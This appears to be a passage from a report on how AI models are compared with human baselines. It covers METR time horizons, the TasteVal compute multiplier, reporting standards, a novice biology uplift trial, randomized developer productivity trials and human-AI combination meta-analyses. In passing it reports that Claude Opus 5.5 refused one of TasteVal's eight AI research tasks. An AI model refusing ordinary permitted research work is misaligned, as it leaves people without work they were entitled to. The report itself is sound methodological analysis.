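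The horizon depends on whose times are used. If everyone in the sample worked twice as fast, every *t* would halve and so would *h*, with no change in the model. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a horizon of 10 hours in contractors' time would be between 33 minutes and 2 hours in maintainers' time. METR therefore describes its figures as the time a new employee or freelancer would need. METR (2026) adds that top engineers would be faster than its sample, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizon by a factor of more than 1.25.

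One such convention is to average the times of only the successful human attempts. In HCAST, the largest of the task sets, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. METR leaves out the human failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, but it counts the agents' failures. A model with a 50% success rate may therefore be about as reliable as the people whose times define the scale.

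### How equal tools become unequal

People and models can get very different use out of the same tools. METR reports that agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people, partly because they write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent can therefore try more approaches under the same time limit. The interfaces also differ, since a person sees a web page while a model receives text or screenshots from its harness.

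Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, came unusually close to giving people and models an identical tool. They wanted to measure how well each designs experiments, separately from how well each writes code. A person or model described an experiment in words, and a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 carried it out and reported the results. The agent was not told whether its instructions came from a person or a model. For each of eight AI research tasks, every participant had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor and 120 hours of wall-clock time.

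The study's main measure is the compute multiplier:

computing time the expert needs to reach a score ÷ computing time the model needs to reach the same score.

If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. GPT-4's was 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, which refused one of the eight tasks, had a multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

Even with the same tools, the experts and the models worked under different conditions. The 24 experts spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about their field beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in pay, and an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the best expert attempt at each task with each model's average over six runs. This favours the experts, because the best of three people would beat a single run of a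 model three times in four even if all four were equally good. Opus 5.5's lead is more convincing as a result.

The multiplier still doesn't measure what either operator adds to the coding agent, but another experiment in the study gives a rough idea. Opus 4.8, the model inside the coding agent, worked on the same tasks with nobody directing it and reached a multiplier of 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80). The best experts, whose multiplier is 1 by definition, did only slightly better when they directed the agent. There is therefore little evidence that expert direction added anything, while Opus 5.5's direction appears to have added a good deal. The comparison isn't exact, because Opus 4.8 reasoned for longer when it worked alone than when it followed instructions.

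### What a baseline has to report

A reader can't interpret a human score without knowing the test conditions. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and describe another point of reference.

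*GAIA* would meet much of this standard, because it explains who answered the questions and how the researchers chose GPT-4's plugins. But even a full description doesn't remove the inequality. Readers still can't tell what GPT-4 would have scored if it had chosen the plugins itself.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate because there is no standard for how experienced the financial modellers should be, how long they should have or whether a colleague should review their work. Instead, it estimates how long each task would take a person. This reason is correct, but it applies equally to models, whose pass rates depend on the harness. Researchers can test two groups of people, as those behind GPQA did, and show how much the result depends on the choice of group.

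Researchers should choose the comparison group based on the question they want to answer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. Such a sample would show whether a system matches people in general, but a hospital choosing between a model and its doctors needs to compare the model with doctors.

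People now use language models as ordinary tools for many kinds of work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business tasks, let its human participants use Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task under a soft limit of four hours. The benchmark compared them with an automated system that also used Opus 4.8, so the difference partly measures what a person adds to that model. The system did worse than the better human attempt on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either person. This isn't strong evidence that people add value, because the system's score is an average of several attempts, and the better of two attempts would often beat such an average even if people and the system were equally good. However, the average leaves out the system's failed builds, which favors the system.

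### A trial with laboratory novices

Access trials measure what a model adds for people who already have other tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and current models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked on five biology tasks without human guidance. The researchers blocked language models for the internet-only group, and the people assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

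The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people in the group with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the result is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect.

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together after seeing the results. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which suggests a modest benefit but doesn't rule out a small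 harm.

The trial measured the effect of having access to a model, whether or not people used it. Some participants barely used the models, and others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens with them. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, because people choose how much to ask. The control group had internet access. Websites and videos can provide some of the same help as a language model, so the models might have added more for people without internet.

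### Experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's best-known access trial. Sixteen developers worked on software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each one. The measure is the percentage change in working time:

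*S* = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1.

The developers received $150 an hour and could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could use search engines in both conditions.

Allowing AI made the tasks take 19% longer. The developers had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They defined the tasks before the random assignment, so they could not inflate AI's benefit by splitting work into more pieces or writing longer code. Unfamiliarity with Cursor may have contributed to the slowdown, since only 44% of the developers had used it before, although the researchers gave them basic training.

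METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. By February 2026, it had collected results from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

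METR believes that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers these figures very weak evidence of how much. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

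Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose every task takes ten hours without AI, and AI saves five hours on half of them and nothing on the rest, for an average saving of 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks AI would help with, only a third of the remaining tasks benefit and the average saving falls to about 17%. If they hold back every task AI would help with, the measured saving is zero.

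More tasks were lost after assignment because some developers were less likely to finish those on which they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Other developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

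Withholding a familiar tool also changes what the trial measures. A developer who has relied on AI for a year may work more slowly without it than they did before adopting it. The measured difference then includes both the help that AI gives and the slowdown from breaking a habit.

METR is considering several other designs. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less realistic than their own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit. But it would make people who dislike working without AI even more likely to refuse to take part, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect.

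### From assisted people to agents working alone

A trial of people working with an agent is a poor measure of what the agent can do alone, because the result includes the time people spend giving instructions, waiting, checking and repairing. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes, and an agent attempts it in 10 minutes and succeeds 70% of the time. If checking the result takes 20 minutes and the developer redoes the failures by hand, the average is 10 + 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 48 minutes, 20% less than working without the agent. If checking takes 45 minutes, the average is 73 minutes, 22% more than working without the agent, even though the agent's success rate is still 70%.

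The laboratory trial's result applies even less directly to a model using tools. A language model can't handle laboratory equipment by itself, so the study has no score for the model alone. The result also depends on whether novices ask useful questions and notice wrong answers, which doesn't matter in the same way for a model connected to laboratory machines.

Participants' skill can raise or lower the measured benefit of a model. Less experienced people can learn more from a model, and Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies usually found larger benefits for them. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects so well that they could learn little from a model. But Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer, which may help explain why models with high scores on biology tests added so little. Neither trial compared novices with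 experts on the same tasks, so these explanations remain untested.

### People alone, the model alone, and both

Adding a third condition, in which the model works alone, shows whether the person is needed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that used the same design for several tasks. In each task, people saw an AI system's prediction and made the final decision.

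| Task | People alone | AI alone | Both | Added to people by AI | Added to AI by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |

On the hotel reviews, people with the AI scored 14 points higher than people alone, but lower than the AI alone. Without the middle column of scores, AI would seem more useful for the reviews than for the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, so people corrected its errors on the birds but overruled its correct answers on the reviews.

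A meta-analysis combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It put different measures on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54).

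Most of those AI systems were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the figures. People working with AI had an advantage of 0.53 over people alone, but a disadvantage of 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52) against whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand, so extraction errors may remain, but the pattern closely matches the earlier one even though the two analyses share almost no studies.

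Part of the disadvantage could be an artefact, because picking the better of two measured averages tends to pick the one that chance has raised. If people and AI were equally good and each average came from 50 measurements, the better one would exceed the true value by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. That is too small to explain a disadvantage of 0.35 by itself, but the excess would be larger with smaller samples.

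Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* include the AI working alone, so the rest can't show whether the person improved on the AI. Results also varied greatly across experiments, and combinations tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This may be due to the kinds of task that are easy to divide rather than to the division itself. To test this, an experimenter would have to randomly assign the same task to people alone, the AI alone, pairs that divide the work, and pairs that don't.
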